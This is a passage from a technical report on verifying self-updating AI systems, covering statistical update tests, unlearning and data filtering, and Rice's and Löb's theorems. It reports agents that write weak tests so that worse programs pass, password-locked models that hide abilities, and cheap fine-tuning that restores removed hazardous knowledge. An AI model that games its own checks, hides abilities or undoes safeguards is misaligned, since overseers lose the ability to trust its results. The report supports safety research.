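Collecting that many invoices at 2,000 a month would take more than 17 months, and someone would have to know the right answer for each. Even then, a new version exactly as good as the old one would pass only about half the time, because the measured difference would fall below zero the rest of the time. Raising that chance to 90% would take about 86,000 cases, according to a formula in *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025).

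A strict margin adds more test cases than a long series of updates does. Under Lonkar's division of the error budget, the hundredth candidate needs less than three times as many cases as the first.

Hoeffding's inequality requires many invoices because it allows for the worst case, in which the two versions disagree on every one. In the earlier compression example, they disagreed on 33 invoices in 1,000. If two equally good versions disagree at that rate, methods that don't assume the worst case need far fewer invoices for the same margin and error level.

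| Method | Approximate cases | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding bound | 34,500 | Independent cases and a sample size fixed in advance |
| Empirical Bernstein bound, which uses the measured spread of the differences | 4,000 | The same |
| Betting test | 1,300 on a typical run | Independent cases, and each bet fixed before its case |
| Normal approximation | 790 | The same as Hoeffding, and enough disagreements for the bell curve to be accurate |

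The normal approximation is risky here because it would be based on about 26 disagreements. The betting test's guarantee holds even with small samples. The tester starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets on each invoice that the new version is less than two points worse. If half the stake is at risk each time, a tie multiplies the stake by 1.01, a win for the new version multiplies it by 1.52, and a loss multiplies it by 0.5.

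If the new version is really two or more points worse, the stake isn't expected to grow, and its chance of ever reaching 1,000 is at most one in 1,000. The tester can therefore check the stake after every case and stop as soon as it reaches 1,000. A fixed-sample test doesn't allow this, because repeated checks give a bad version more chances to pass. Stopping early saves fewer cases when an update changes many answers.

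Wu and colleagues also describe an exact test that counts only the cases on which the versions disagree. If the new version is no better, it should win at most half of them on average. This test suits a rule that requires improvement. It would need adapting for a rule with a non-inferiority margin, because the expected share of wins would then depend on how often the versions disagree, which is unknown.

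For a fixed list of tasks, *Pay Once, Certify Every Round* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) combines betting with predictions from earlier rounds. In six recorded series of prompt edits, the method reached a decision after reading 19.4% of the scores on average and made no wrong decisions. The guarantee covers only the tasks on the list, so it would apply to an invoice archive but not to next month's invoices.

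Reusing test cases can save even more if the developer learns only whether each candidate passed. Suppose a series has 100 decisions and at most five acceptances. The developer can then receive at most 101⁵ different sequences of results, and a proof can allow for all of them. With three abilities and a total error level of 5%, a formula from Hamm and Zhang shows that one reusable set about 3.3 times as large as a single fresh sample can replace 100 fresh samples. A developer would want to know which invoices the assistant got wrong, but the guarantee fails if the developer sees them.

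Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, tested a method for reused benchmarks. All the updates accepted under this method were real improvements, whereas up to 20.7% of those accepted under competing methods were not. The method caused almost no loss in final performance.

Some researchers consider control over a whole series too strict. *PACE* (Shawn, 2026) limits the chance of error in each decision separately, because a correction across rounds sometimes missed the real improvement entirely. This does not limit the chance of a bad update somewhere in the series. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) takes a middle course by limiting the expected share of accepted updates that are bad.

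Gao and colleagues compared the methods on agents that edited their own prompts, memory and workflows, with 200 validation cases per dataset. Of two methods that control errors over the whole series, one accepted no updates and the other accepted three across all runs. With their own method, 2.78% of accepted updates brought no improvement, compared with 45.59% for a rule that accepted any higher score. However, their test does not count a loss of up to ten points against the latest accepted version as an error, so the guarantee allows a drop of almost 30 points over three accepted updates. The largest average drop they measured was 0.27 points.

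### Abilities and cases outside the test

These guarantees cover only the listed abilities, measured on cases like those in the test. A fine-tune could pass every test and still make the assistant worse at handling a type of invoice that nobody thought to include.

The list contains what the provider promised, and the operator can add to it. Handwritten invoices, for example, can have their own entry and margin. Lonkar recommends a separate hard limit for rare but serious failures, or a limit on how often they happen, because an average score would hide them. Under Lonkar's error budget, going from three entries to 30 raises the number of cases needed for each test by only about 44%. The operator can draw the cases at random from recent invoices and repeat the test when the invoices change.

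This reply is convincing for common tasks, but rare ones take a long time to test. If a tenth of the company's 2,000 monthly invoices are handwritten, even the 1,300 handwritten cases needed for a betting test take six and a half months to collect. An update can also change the cases it will face, for instance by asking suppliers to resend bad scans. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) adds a correction for such shifts but does not prove that the combined method is safe.

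A test can also be too easy. Schumi and Wittes (2011) point out in *Through the looking glass* that a trial unable to tell a good drug from a useless one may show "non-inferiority" anyway, because both groups do equally well. Similarly, a damaged assistant might score as well as a sound one on clean, printed invoices. European regulators suggest adding a placebo group to drug trials where possible. The operator can similarly include a deliberately weakened version of the assistant and confirm that it fails the test.

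Even a demanding test can miss the loss of a backup safeguard. Hamm and Zhang note that if several safeguards prevent the same failure, an update that removes one of them changes no score. For example, if the assistant checked each total against both the line items and the purchase order, an update that dropped one check would still pass as long as the other caught the same errors. The operator can find such a loss by disabling one check at a time and rerunning the test.

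## Showing that an undeclared ability is absent

Besides checking the declared abilities, the invoice company's security team wants to know what the assistant can't do. For example, the fine-tune on old e-mails may have taught it to write a payment approval that could pass for a manager's. A tester can show that this ability is present by finding one method that reliably brings it out, but showing that it is absent requires ruling out every method.

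### Why failed tests do not prove absence

The argument against proving absence by testing has three premises:

1. A system has an ability if at least one prompt, tool setup or modest amount of training brings it out.
2. A test tries only some of these methods.
3. The failure of one method does not rule out the success of another.

A failed test therefore shows only that the methods tried did not work. This reasoning is valid, but a critic can object to each premise.

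The first may make abilities too easy to have. If a week of training counts as bringing an ability out, a model can already do anything that someone could teach it in a week. A critic would count only what the model had before the training. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, offer a way to measure the difference. They train a model on a series of examples and record its loss on each one, ℓᵢ, just before it learns from that example. The loss is the number of bits needed to encode the right answer using the model's predictions. If *L* is the trained model's average loss on new examples, the information absorbed is:

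EDL = Σ (ℓᵢ − *L*)

Suppose a model starts by guessing among four answers, a loss of two bits per example, and training reduces its loss to 0.1 bits. If it needs only ten examples to identify the task, it absorbs about 19 bits and probably had the ability all along. If its loss instead falls slowly over 10,000 examples, averaging one bit above the final level, it absorbs 10,000 bits and the training probably taught it something new.

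However, a tester has to do the training to find this out, since a latent ability and a missing one can look identical beforehand, as Donoway and colleagues point out. The security team also has little reason to care whether an attacker who trains the model for an afternoon is eliciting an ability or teaching it. The premise therefore holds if it includes a budget, but "absent" then means only that bringing out the ability would take more than the budget allows.

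As for the second premise, nobody can try every prompt. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ prompts of 20 tokens. But a tester may not need to try them all if one strong method nearly always does at least as well as the others. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) looked for such a method in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They took 65 versions of Llama 3 8B that had been through *unlearning*, training meant to remove an ability (here, knowledge of hazardous biology), and tried to recover the knowledge with five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering with the model's weights or internal activations. Fine-tuning usually recovered more than the best prompts did. Three factors also explained 89% of the variation in the attacks' success, so results from some methods help to predict results from others.

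This tends to hold but is not guaranteed. The original model scored 70% before any unlearning. The best prompt attack raised its score to 75%, while the best tampering attack raised it only to 71%.

The third premise is correct, but a failed attempt to reveal an ability can still make it much less likely that the ability exists. Suppose the team thinks there is a 30% chance that the assistant has the ability, and tests for it with a method that would reveal it nine times in ten. If the method doesn't reveal the ability, the probability drops to about 4%. If a second, independent method of the same quality doesn't reveal it either, the probability drops to about 0.4%.

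Some methods may be about that good. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt and Roger (2024) trained models to hide certain abilities unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often brought out these abilities without the password. They warn that this may not work when nobody can supply good demonstrations, for instance because the model is better at the task than people are. A model may also perform below its ability on a test, which makes any failure weaker evidence that the ability is absent. And if methods tend to succeed and fail together, as they did for Che and colleagues, a second failure adds less evidence than the calculation suggests.

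Testing can therefore show that an ability is improbable within a stated budget. Proving that the ability is absent would require another method, and there is a well-known argument that no such method can exist.

### Rice's theorem

The argument relies on a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953. It concerns properties of the function a program computes, as opposed to properties of its code. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether that program has the property.

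*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reproduces the standard proof. Suppose a program *q* has the property and a program that never produces an answer lacks it. (If the program that never answers has the property, the same proof works for the opposite property.) For any program *x* and input *w*, we can build a new program that runs *x* on *w* and then, if that run stops, behaves exactly like *q*. The new program has the property if and only if *x* stops on *w*. An algorithm that could tell whether any given program has the property could therefore also tell whether any program stops on a given input, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

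Researchers disagree about what the theorem shows about AI systems. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) applies it directly to interactive agents, on the grounds that an agent and its environment together compute a function. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, argues that the theorem cannot in general settle whether an arbitrary machine has a given trait, so a trait such as being contained is not necessarily undecidable.

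The theorem does not apply to a fixed network with bounded input and output. Such a network has a finite number of possible inputs and always finishes, so a tester could in principle test every one. A tester could also determine in principle whether an ability can be elicited within a limited budget, because the budget allows only a finite number of prompts, settings and training runs. In practice, there are too many cases to test, even for prompts of 20 tokens.

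Fine-tuning raises another problem for the appeal to Rice's theorem, which covers only properties of the function that a network currently computes. Two networks can compute the same function with different weights, and so respond differently to the same training. The abilities that an hour of training would bring out therefore depend on more than that function.

The theorem does apply to the class of all agents that have unlimited memory and can write and run programs, because such agents can carry out any computation. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) studies a gatekeeper that has to approve or reject programs written by an AI assistant. If the rule is that a program must never perform a forbidden action, the gatekeeper can confirm every violation by running the program until the violation happens. But no sound set of machine-checkable rules can certify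 every safe program.

One of Pérez-Acle's examples is a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs the forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program passes every test of up to a million steps, but it is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, so certifying that it is safe would mean proving the conjecture.

Real computers have limited memory, which makes the question decidable again. A program with *m* bits of memory has at most 2ᵐ states, so if it receives no new input, it must return to an earlier state within 2ᵐ steps and then repeat itself. If it has not misbehaved by then, it never will. But even with 300 bits of memory, which is less than 40 bytes, checking this could take about 10⁹⁰ steps.

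Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right about *m*-bit programs needs almost *m* bits of memory or more, depending on the length of its own code. He also concludes that such a checker can need on the order of 2ᵐ steps, but this does not follow. The proof uses a program that runs the checker on itself and does the opposite of what the checker predicts. That program may need more than *m* bits, in which case a checker for *m*-bit programs doesn't have to be right about it. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found that the difficulty comes mainly from programs designed to cause it.

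Like the result of Harrison and colleagues on leaking rights, Rice's theorem is about a whole class of programs, so it does not rule out proofs about particular systems. A gatekeeper can approve programs that are simple enough to check and refuse the rest. That works for permissions, but an ability such as writing a convincing approval is harder to check in practice, because there are many cases and "convincing" has no precise specification.

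### How long an absence lasts

Developers have two main ways to keep an ability out of a model. They can filter the relevant text out of the training data, or train the model on everything and use unlearning afterwards. In either case, a later update may bring the ability back.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested filtering the training data of language models with 6.9 billion weights, trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their strictest filter removed every document that contained two or more terms from a list related to hazardous biology, about 8% of the main training set. They measured the effect with multiple-choice questions on harmless biology related to the hazardous kind. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the full set, so they used subsets that are harder to guess. The models trained on filtered data did no better than chance when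 they had to judge each answer without seeing the others. Their general abilities showed no decline.

O'Brien and colleagues then trained the filtered models on relevant text for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted over ten times as much of this training as models with the best safeguards added afterwards. Training on unrelated text restored none of the knowledge. However, the filtered models could answer the questions when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, and no safeguard withstood such passages combined with further training. A system may therefore have an ability that its model's weights lack, for example if an operator connects a search tool that can supply the knowledge the filter removed.

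The resistance is also small in absolute terms. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that someone who already had suitable data could undo the *Deep Ignorance* safeguard with less than $100 of computing. O'Brien and colleagues expect the data to be the greater obstacle, and note that the harmless questions and texts they used cost over $200,000 to create.

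Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of models that predict protein sequences. This reduced performance on viral proteins, more so in larger models, and hardly affected performance on other proteins. But further training on the missing sequences restored the lost performance in models of every size, and it cost at most about $80 even for the largest model, which has three billion weights.

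More precise filtering lasts somewhat longer. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in and removed individual medical tokens instead of whole documents. The largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. Restoring it to the unfiltered level took 13 times as much additional training as restoring a model treated with RMU, a common unlearning method.

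In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical documents and also regularly trained the model to predict some of them badly. The table shows how many million tokens of further training each model needed to match an unfiltered model at predicting medical text.

| Method | 113M weights | 224M | 521M | 1,030M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Filtering tokens | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
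| Filtering documents, then unlearning (RMU) | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Filtering documents and suppression during training | 0.39 | 0.47 | 1.58 | 2.09 |

For the largest model, suppression increased the further training needed about twentyfold compared with filtering alone, but this was still only two million tokens, about 0.01% of the roughly 20 billion used to train that model. Glarou and Jaggi also changed two settings for the largest model, so its differences from the smaller models may not be due to size alone. Even when the suppressed models predicted medical text well, they still did worse on medical questions than the filtered ones, so the ability was not fully restored.

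Abilities removed by unlearning usually return much faster. The eight methods that Che and colleagues compared lowered the biology score from 70% to between 24% and 32% (guessing would score 25%). After the best tampering attack, seven of the eight scored 57% to 71%. The eighth rose only to 36%, but that model struggled to write fluently. In *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026), 25 steps of training raised an unlearned Qwen3-8B from 38.9% to 61.0%, close to its original 64.8%. With a more resistant method, the score still reached 58.4% after 100 steps, about six points below the original. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning, concludes that current methods often suppress knowledge without erasing it.

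For a system that keeps changing, the most worrying result is that training can restore a removed ability even when it is neither hostile nor related to that ability. In *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026), 200 steps of training on ordinary encyclopedia articles restored the original biology scores of models treated with older unlearning methods. The paper's own method held up better against training on unrelated text, but not against training on related documents. If the invoice assistant's vendor had used unlearning to remove a dangerous ability, the fine-tune on old e-mails could bring it back by accident. As the paper suggests, a vendor that controls the weights can reapply the unlearning after each update with little compute.

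Developers can also build a model so that an ability is easy to remove. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a single model trained with separate modules for subjects such as virology and cybersecurity. In models of up to five billion weights, switching off a module had nearly the same effect as training a new model without that subject's data. A vendor could therefore serve the invoice company a version without the cybersecurity module. Roland and colleagues tested whether training on about half a million tokens would restore the missing subjects. They expect more training to restore part of the ability, as with filtered models.

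### OpenAI's test before releasing gpt-oss

Before publishing the weights of gpt-oss-120b in 2025, OpenAI had to judge whether the model lacked dangerous abilities. Once the weights were public, anyone could fine-tune them, and OpenAI could not withdraw them. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues therefore tried to make the model as dangerous as they could in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They assumed an attacker with technical experts and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, and trained copies of the model to stop refusing requests and to do well in biology or cybersecurity.

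OpenAI compared the copies with o3, a model it had already placed below its "High" level of risk. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The biology copy beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. On tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3. The cybersecurity copy scored below o3 on every test, and none of the models could break into a simulated network without hints. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), its safety advisory group concluded that the model had not reached "High" in either field.

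This is much better evidence than a round of prompting, because the testers used OpenAI's own training methods and had more resources than most attackers. But the study does not measure how far o3 is from the "High" level, so the safety margin is unknown. Wallace and colleagues also say they may have fallen short of the maximum because their training sets were small, their tools were simple, and they did not add back the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

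The result is also limited to the methods of 2025, while the weights remain available to people with newer methods. GPT-6 Astra's edit of a small Qwen model is one example of what later methods can bring out.

### What a developer can show instead

A developer who cannot prove that an ability is absent can still fine-tune a copy of the model for that ability and test the copy. If the copy fails the test, the developer has evidence that producing the ability would take more fine-tuning than was tried. The test requires access to the weights or to a fine-tuning service. Many customers have neither and will have to rely on the vendor.

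The tester should first try the same procedure on a model in which someone has hidden the ability, as Greenblatt and Roger did. If the procedure misses an ability known to be there, then failing to find it in the real model is only weak evidence that it is absent. The tester should also repeat the test after the weights change or someone connects a tool that could supply missing knowledge.

A second option is to require a safety margin below the level that would cause concern. Che and colleagues compare this kind of testing to engineering, where designers build structures to bear several times the expected load. The margin has to cover sampling error and the chance that someone finds a better method. Suppose the threshold of concern is a 50% success rate, and the best method found so far gets 30% on 400 test items. Sampling error takes up about four points of the 20-point margin at 95% confidence,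 which leaves 16 for better methods.

Sixteen points may not be enough, since two settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the ARC-AGI-3 games by 25 points without any training. No theorem limits how much a new method can add, so the developer has to estimate the allowance from past cases like this one and retest as methods improve. The margin then supports the claim that the system stays below the threshold as long as new methods add less than the allowance.

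The third option is to assume that the ability is present and limit the system's permissions. If developers can prove that the runtime blocks undeclared actions, they do not have to show which abilities the model lacks. The proof gives no protection if someone obtains the weights and runs them elsewhere, and it does not cover what people do with the system's output.

Limiting permissions is the sensible choice for the forged payment approval. Current language models imitate business e-mails easily, so a fine-tuned copy would almost certainly pass the test. The security team should therefore treat the ability as present. The assistant can save a forged approval as a draft but cannot send it. A clerk could still mistake the draft for a real approval and send it, so the company should also accept approvals only through a channel that the assistant cannot write to.

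## Systems that approve their own updates

In the tests and proofs described so far, updates were judged from outside the system, either by an operator who ran the comparison or by a small program that checked the proof. Some agents now rewrite their own prompts, tools and code, and decide which changes to keep. Such an agent can approve a bad update by weakening the test. If it is also allowed to change the checker, one wrong approval can affect every later one.

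### Agents that write their own tests

In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models a weak program for playing an Atari game and some tests for it. Each model rewrote both for ten rounds. Guo and colleagues then scored the final programs on hidden runs under altered conditions, such as a game that sometimes repeats the player's last action.

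Across five games, all 35 final programs scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on the models' own tests. But fifteen of them played worse than random play, including six that lost every point at Pong. The models had no information about the altered conditions, which may explain part of the gap between the test scores and the actual play.

One apparent remedy is to let the tests change only by getting stricter. The table gives average scores over three runs of Breakout.

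| Model | No protection | Own tests may only get stricter | Hidden outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.0 | 4.5 | 14.4 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 7.9 | 8.4 | 30.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5.6 | 2.4 | 13.5 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 19.1 | 9.3 | 35.1 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.4 | 11.7 | 20.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.4 | 7.2 | 15.2 |

Stricter tests left four of the six models worse off than they were with no protection, because a test can get stricter on cases that don't resemble real use. The outside audit compares the new program with the current one on hidden runs, returns only an accept or reject decision to the model, and restores the old program if the new one does clearly worse. When the audit also returned its scores to the models, Doubao's average fell from 35.1 to 12.7.

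Much of the benefit may come from restoring old versions. In a smaller comparison of four models with equal numbers of proposals, the average was 7.7 without protection, 13.9 when the model's own tests decided whether to restore the old version, and 15.4 with the outside audit.

### Updates that depend on the gate

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no automatic gate that always finishes with an answer can be right about every possible update. The proof constructs an update that runs the gate on itself, then fails its task if the gate accepts it and succeeds if the gate rejects it, so the gate is wrong either way. This result is close to Rice's theorem, but the proof also shows how to build the update that defeats a given gate. Hiding the gate's code makes that update harder to find, but the update still exists.

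The proof requires programs that can run without a time limit. If the gate scores each candidate within a time limit and the list of candidates is finite, it can always decide correctly, as measured by the timed score. The trick update then fails because running the gate takes longer than the limit.

But the timed score can rise while the system gets worse. Suppose a program solves ten tasks, all slightly too slowly for the time limit, so its timed score is 0. Each update makes one task fast enough to pass and breaks another. After five updates, the timed score is 5, but the program can solve only five of the ten tasks. Comparing it with a fixed reference version wouldn't reveal the loss, because that version's timed score was 0. Moser and colleagues recommend an occasional test with a longer time limit, which would reveal it.

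Statistical gates also have limits. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) studies when such a gate can keep accepting improvements forever while its total risk stays finite.

### The Gödel machine

The Gödel machine is a design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is an improvement. As Schmidhuber (2003) describes it in *Gödel Machines*, it starts with ordinary problem-solving code and a proof searcher, which systematically tries out programs that generate proofs. The searcher looks for a proof of a "target theorem" about a particular new program and a time *t*:

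*u*(switch at *t*) > *u*(do not switch at *t*)

Here *u* is the expected utility, such as the total reward over the machine's remaining lifetime. If the searcher finds a proof before time *t*, the machine switches to the new program. That program may replace almost all the software, including the proof searcher.

The searcher needs axioms about everything that affects the comparison:

- *Hardware*: how each instruction changes the machine's memory.
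- *Rewards*: the value of inputs and the cost of computing and acting.
- *Environment*: which inputs may follow the machine's outputs, possibly with probabilities.
- *Mathematics*: arithmetic, probability and the handling of text strings.
- *Starting state*: the machine's own initial code.
- *Utility*: the overall goal.

Schmidhuber proves that any switch the machine makes is better than waiting for an alternative. The proof is short because "do not switch" already includes every program the searcher might find later. The proof assumes consistent axioms. For the result to hold in the real world, the axioms must also be true, because a machine with false axioms about its environment could prove that a harmful rewrite is useful. Nobody knows how to write complete axioms for the invoice company's suppliers and clerks.

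The machine also ignores any improvement it cannot prove. Moser and colleagues show that, without time limits, every gate of this kind misses infinitely many real improvements. Schmidhuber replies that if no proof exists, humans can't do much either. But people often adopt updates based on tests, without proof.

A Gödel machine protects only what its utility function rewards. If that function doesn't include the declared set, a rewrite that drops supplier lookups or adds access to a new database counts as an improvement whenever it raises expected utility.

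### The Löbian obstacle

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which in turn approve similar ones, like a repeating pattern of tiles. They found that an agent that relies on proof has trouble approving even a successor that reasons exactly as it does.

Suppose system A makes payments and acts only if its theory *T* proves that the action is safe. A *theory* here is a set of axioms and rules strong enough for arithmetic. System A evaluates a proposed replacement, B, which uses the same theory but finds proofs faster. Let *b* be the action of paying invoice 4417, let *S*(*b*) mean "*b* is safe", and let □*S*(*b*) mean "*T* proves *S*(*b*)".

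1. A reads B's code and proves that if B does *b*, then □*S*(*b*).
2. A wants to prove that if B does *b*, then *S*(*b*).
3. To get from one to the other, A needs □*S*(*b*) → *S*(*b*): if *T* proves that *b* is safe, then *b* is safe.

*Löb's theorem* (1955) limits when a theory can prove the statement in step 3. If *T* proves □φ → φ for some statement φ, then *T* proves φ. A can therefore prove step 3 only if *T* can already prove that paying invoice 4417 is safe. But B is meant to judge future payments that A has never examined.

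A also cannot prove step 3 for all actions at once. Suppose invoice 4417 is a duplicate, and *T* proves that paying it is unsafe. If *T* also proved step 3, then by Löb's theorem it would prove that paying the invoice is safe, and *T* would be inconsistent. A consistent theory therefore cannot prove that everything it proves is true.

Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which states that a consistent theory of this kind can't prove its own consistency. Suppose *T* proves □φ → φ, and let *T*′ be *T* with the added axiom that φ is false. Then *T*′ proves that *T* does not prove φ. *T*′ therefore proves its own consistency, because a contradiction in *T*′ would mean that *T* proves φ. By Gödel's theorem, *T*′ must be inconsistent, so *T* proves φ.

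If *T* is sound, B is as safe as A, but A can't prove it this way. Limiting the length of proofs doesn't remove the problem in general, because a version of Löb's theorem also applies to proof searches with a length limit.

A Gödel machine has the same difficulty when it considers a faster proof searcher. Schmidhuber suggests that it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of part of the searcher is worthwhile. That is plausible if the benefit is saved computing time. But if the benefit is the better rewrites that the faster searcher will find later, the machine has to assume that any rewrite it can prove useful from its axioms really is useful.

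### Ways round the obstacle

A system can approve a successor that uses a weaker theory. Let *T*₀ be ordinary arithmetic, let *T*₁ add the axiom that whatever *T*₀ proves is true, and let *T*₂ do the same for *T*₁. A system that uses *T*₂ can approve a successor that uses *T*₁, which can approve one that uses *T*₀. Each version can prove less than the one before, and the chain ends at *T*₀. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, notes that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also give two constructions of endless chains in which deductive power never falls below a chosen level.

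Conversely, an agent that trusts its successors too easily can put off a task forever because it can always do it later. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the procrastination paradox. If every version of the assistant leaves an invoice for the next version to pay, no version ever pays it.

Weaver suggests that the first agent keep control of actions and rely on the successor only for judgements about them, which Weaver considers an easier problem. For a self-modifying machine, this would mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite, so the part that acts could never improve.

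Another approach is to change the rules of reasoning. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once they allow self-referential sentences, because their rules are enough to derive Löb's theorem. It presents two logics that avoid this problem. Any such logic must weaken at least one of the usual rules or limit self-reference, so it gives up some ordinary inferences.

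*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies agents that maximise expected utility, because Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. In the paper's simplest result, the agent chooses its response to every possible observation in one calculation, and utility depends only on outward behaviour. Any plan that involves self-modification can therefore be matched by an equally good plan that produces the same behaviour without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, though it may be indifferent. It also never has to trust a later version's judgement, because it has already planned every response.

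A more realistic agent decides one action at a time. The theorem for this case requires the extra assumption that if another plan is at least as good as the agent's own, the agent also rates each action in that plan at least as highly as its own action. Demski and colleagues call this a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" and then try others. They present all their results as sketches.

Löb's theorem may also not apply to estimators that revise a best guess as they receive arguments. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) describes it as plausible that such an estimator could trust itself, but adds that investigating this properly requires a clearer idea of how the estimator would work.

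### From goals to capability sets

This research is about whether successors keep the same goals and safety properties. A successor can keep the same goal and gain new capabilities, which are usually the reason for building it. Proving that a goal persists therefore doesn't show that the successor has only its declared capabilities (containment) or that it still has all of them (retention).

The obstacle affects permissions only if the system approves its own actions or rights. If a runtime that the assistant cannot edit checks every action against a fixed list, nobody has to trust the assistant's reasoning. But if the assistant could add any permission it proved safe, approving a successor would mean trusting the successor's proofs, as in the payment example. The operator can test abilities by measuring how often the new version extracts the right total, without assuming anything about the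 theory it uses.

Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, distinguishes better search from wider permissions. In 36,864 paired runs of a program-repair agent, feedback from failed attempts reduced the number of calls to the checker but did not change which tasks the checker could accept. A change in permissions added a task that no program could have completed under the old permissions. Better search can still raise the success rate within a fixed budget.

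### A checker that approves its replacement

Milawa, a program that finds and checks mathematical proofs, can replace its own checker. It accepts a new checker only after a proof that the original could also prove anything the new one can. This is containment again, applied to the statements each checker accepts. Because the proof only compares the two checkers and doesn't have to show that their theorems are true, Löb's theorem does not block it.

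*A self-verifying theorem prover*, the thesis behind Milawa, uses this method to build a series of checkers up to Level 11. Higher levels accept larger steps, so proofs can be shorter and faster to check. But no level can prove a statement that the first level could not.

All this trust depends on the Level 1 checker, which is simple enough for people to check by reading. *The Reflective Milawa Theorem Prover is Sound* (Davis and Myreen) uses a separate prover, HOL4, to show that Milawa's 1,700-line core can never prove a false statement. The proof also covers the machine code that runs the core. Anyone who relies on this result has to trust HOL4 instead.

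### Falsifiable release gates

Engineers usually address this by keeping the checker outside the system's control. Soni (2026), in *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems*, describes Antahkarana, an open-source runtime for agents that can propose changes to themselves but can't edit the gate that accepts those changes. Every release must also pass the tests from all earlier releases. The suite grew from 122 tests to 563 over the releases described.

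Six rules, which Soni calls standing invariants, apply to every release:

- Every action goes through one control point, which must issue a token for that particular action.
- The system may make its own policy stricter, but only a person can approve a looser one.
- Every decision by a model or a person goes into a log that reveals tampering.
- The control point works with hashes of content, so it need not store the content itself.
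- A feature costs nothing until someone uses it.
- Developers write a feature's tests before the feature.

A proposed policy change can only alter rules such as a threshold or a blocked category, because the proposal format cannot express changes to the gate or the tests. Software checks whether the change is stricter instead of relying on the proposer's description. In one demonstration, the system proposed notifying someone at a risk score of 0.59 instead of 0.80, and the gate adopted the change automatically.

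Under the second rule, automatic updates can only remove actions from the set the policy allows, so if the first policy stays within the declared permissions, every later policy does too. Guo and colleagues' stricter tests did not have this effect, because making a test stricter does not limit what a program does if the test covers the wrong cases.

The rule does not protect retention, because a series of small restrictions could leave the invoice assistant unable to look up some suppliers. Soni's gate also checks for false alarms on recorded cases, but this helps only if the records include lookups of those suppliers.

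Soni verifies parts of the design by checking every state of a small model. The memory model has operations to add, consolidate, pin and forget records. Starting from the initial state, a program follows every possible operation until it finds no new states. It finds 273 and checks four conditions in each:

- Forgetting a record also removes everything derived from it.
- Consolidation does not lose content that someone could retrieve.
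- The system never removes a pinned record.
- The index lists exactly the records that exist.

To show that the checker can detect faults, Soni gives it four deliberately broken models, and it finds the shortest route to a violation in each. A separate model of the control point has 291 states. Soni's summary table lists that count for all six numbered action-safety invariants, but the text describes an exhaustive check of only three.

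A fault that needs more records than the model allows would not appear among the 273 states. An inductive proof would remove this limit, and Soni plans to attempt one. The model also leaves out the learned function that scores risk. If that function gave a harmful payment a low score, the control point would issue a valid token and every invariant about tokens would still hold.

The model also has to match the code. Soni replays recorded runs through it and stops a release if the model rejects one. The model accepted a million synthetic traces, but these were legal by design, so they provide little evidence about the real software. The claim that the core invariants held through six further releases depends mostly on the replayed runs and ordinary tests, because checking an unchanged model gives the same result even if the code has changed. Soni acknowledges that the proof is limited to small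 models and that all the results come from his own tests.

A different gate in the same runtime accepts only changes that bring a verified gain in a model's abilities. In one run on real hardware, a small model's accuracy rose from 20% to 70%, and the gate rejected a change that only made the model more confident. But none of the gate's five conditions compares the new version with a list of declared abilities, so an accepted change could add an undeclared one.

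### Who updates the checker

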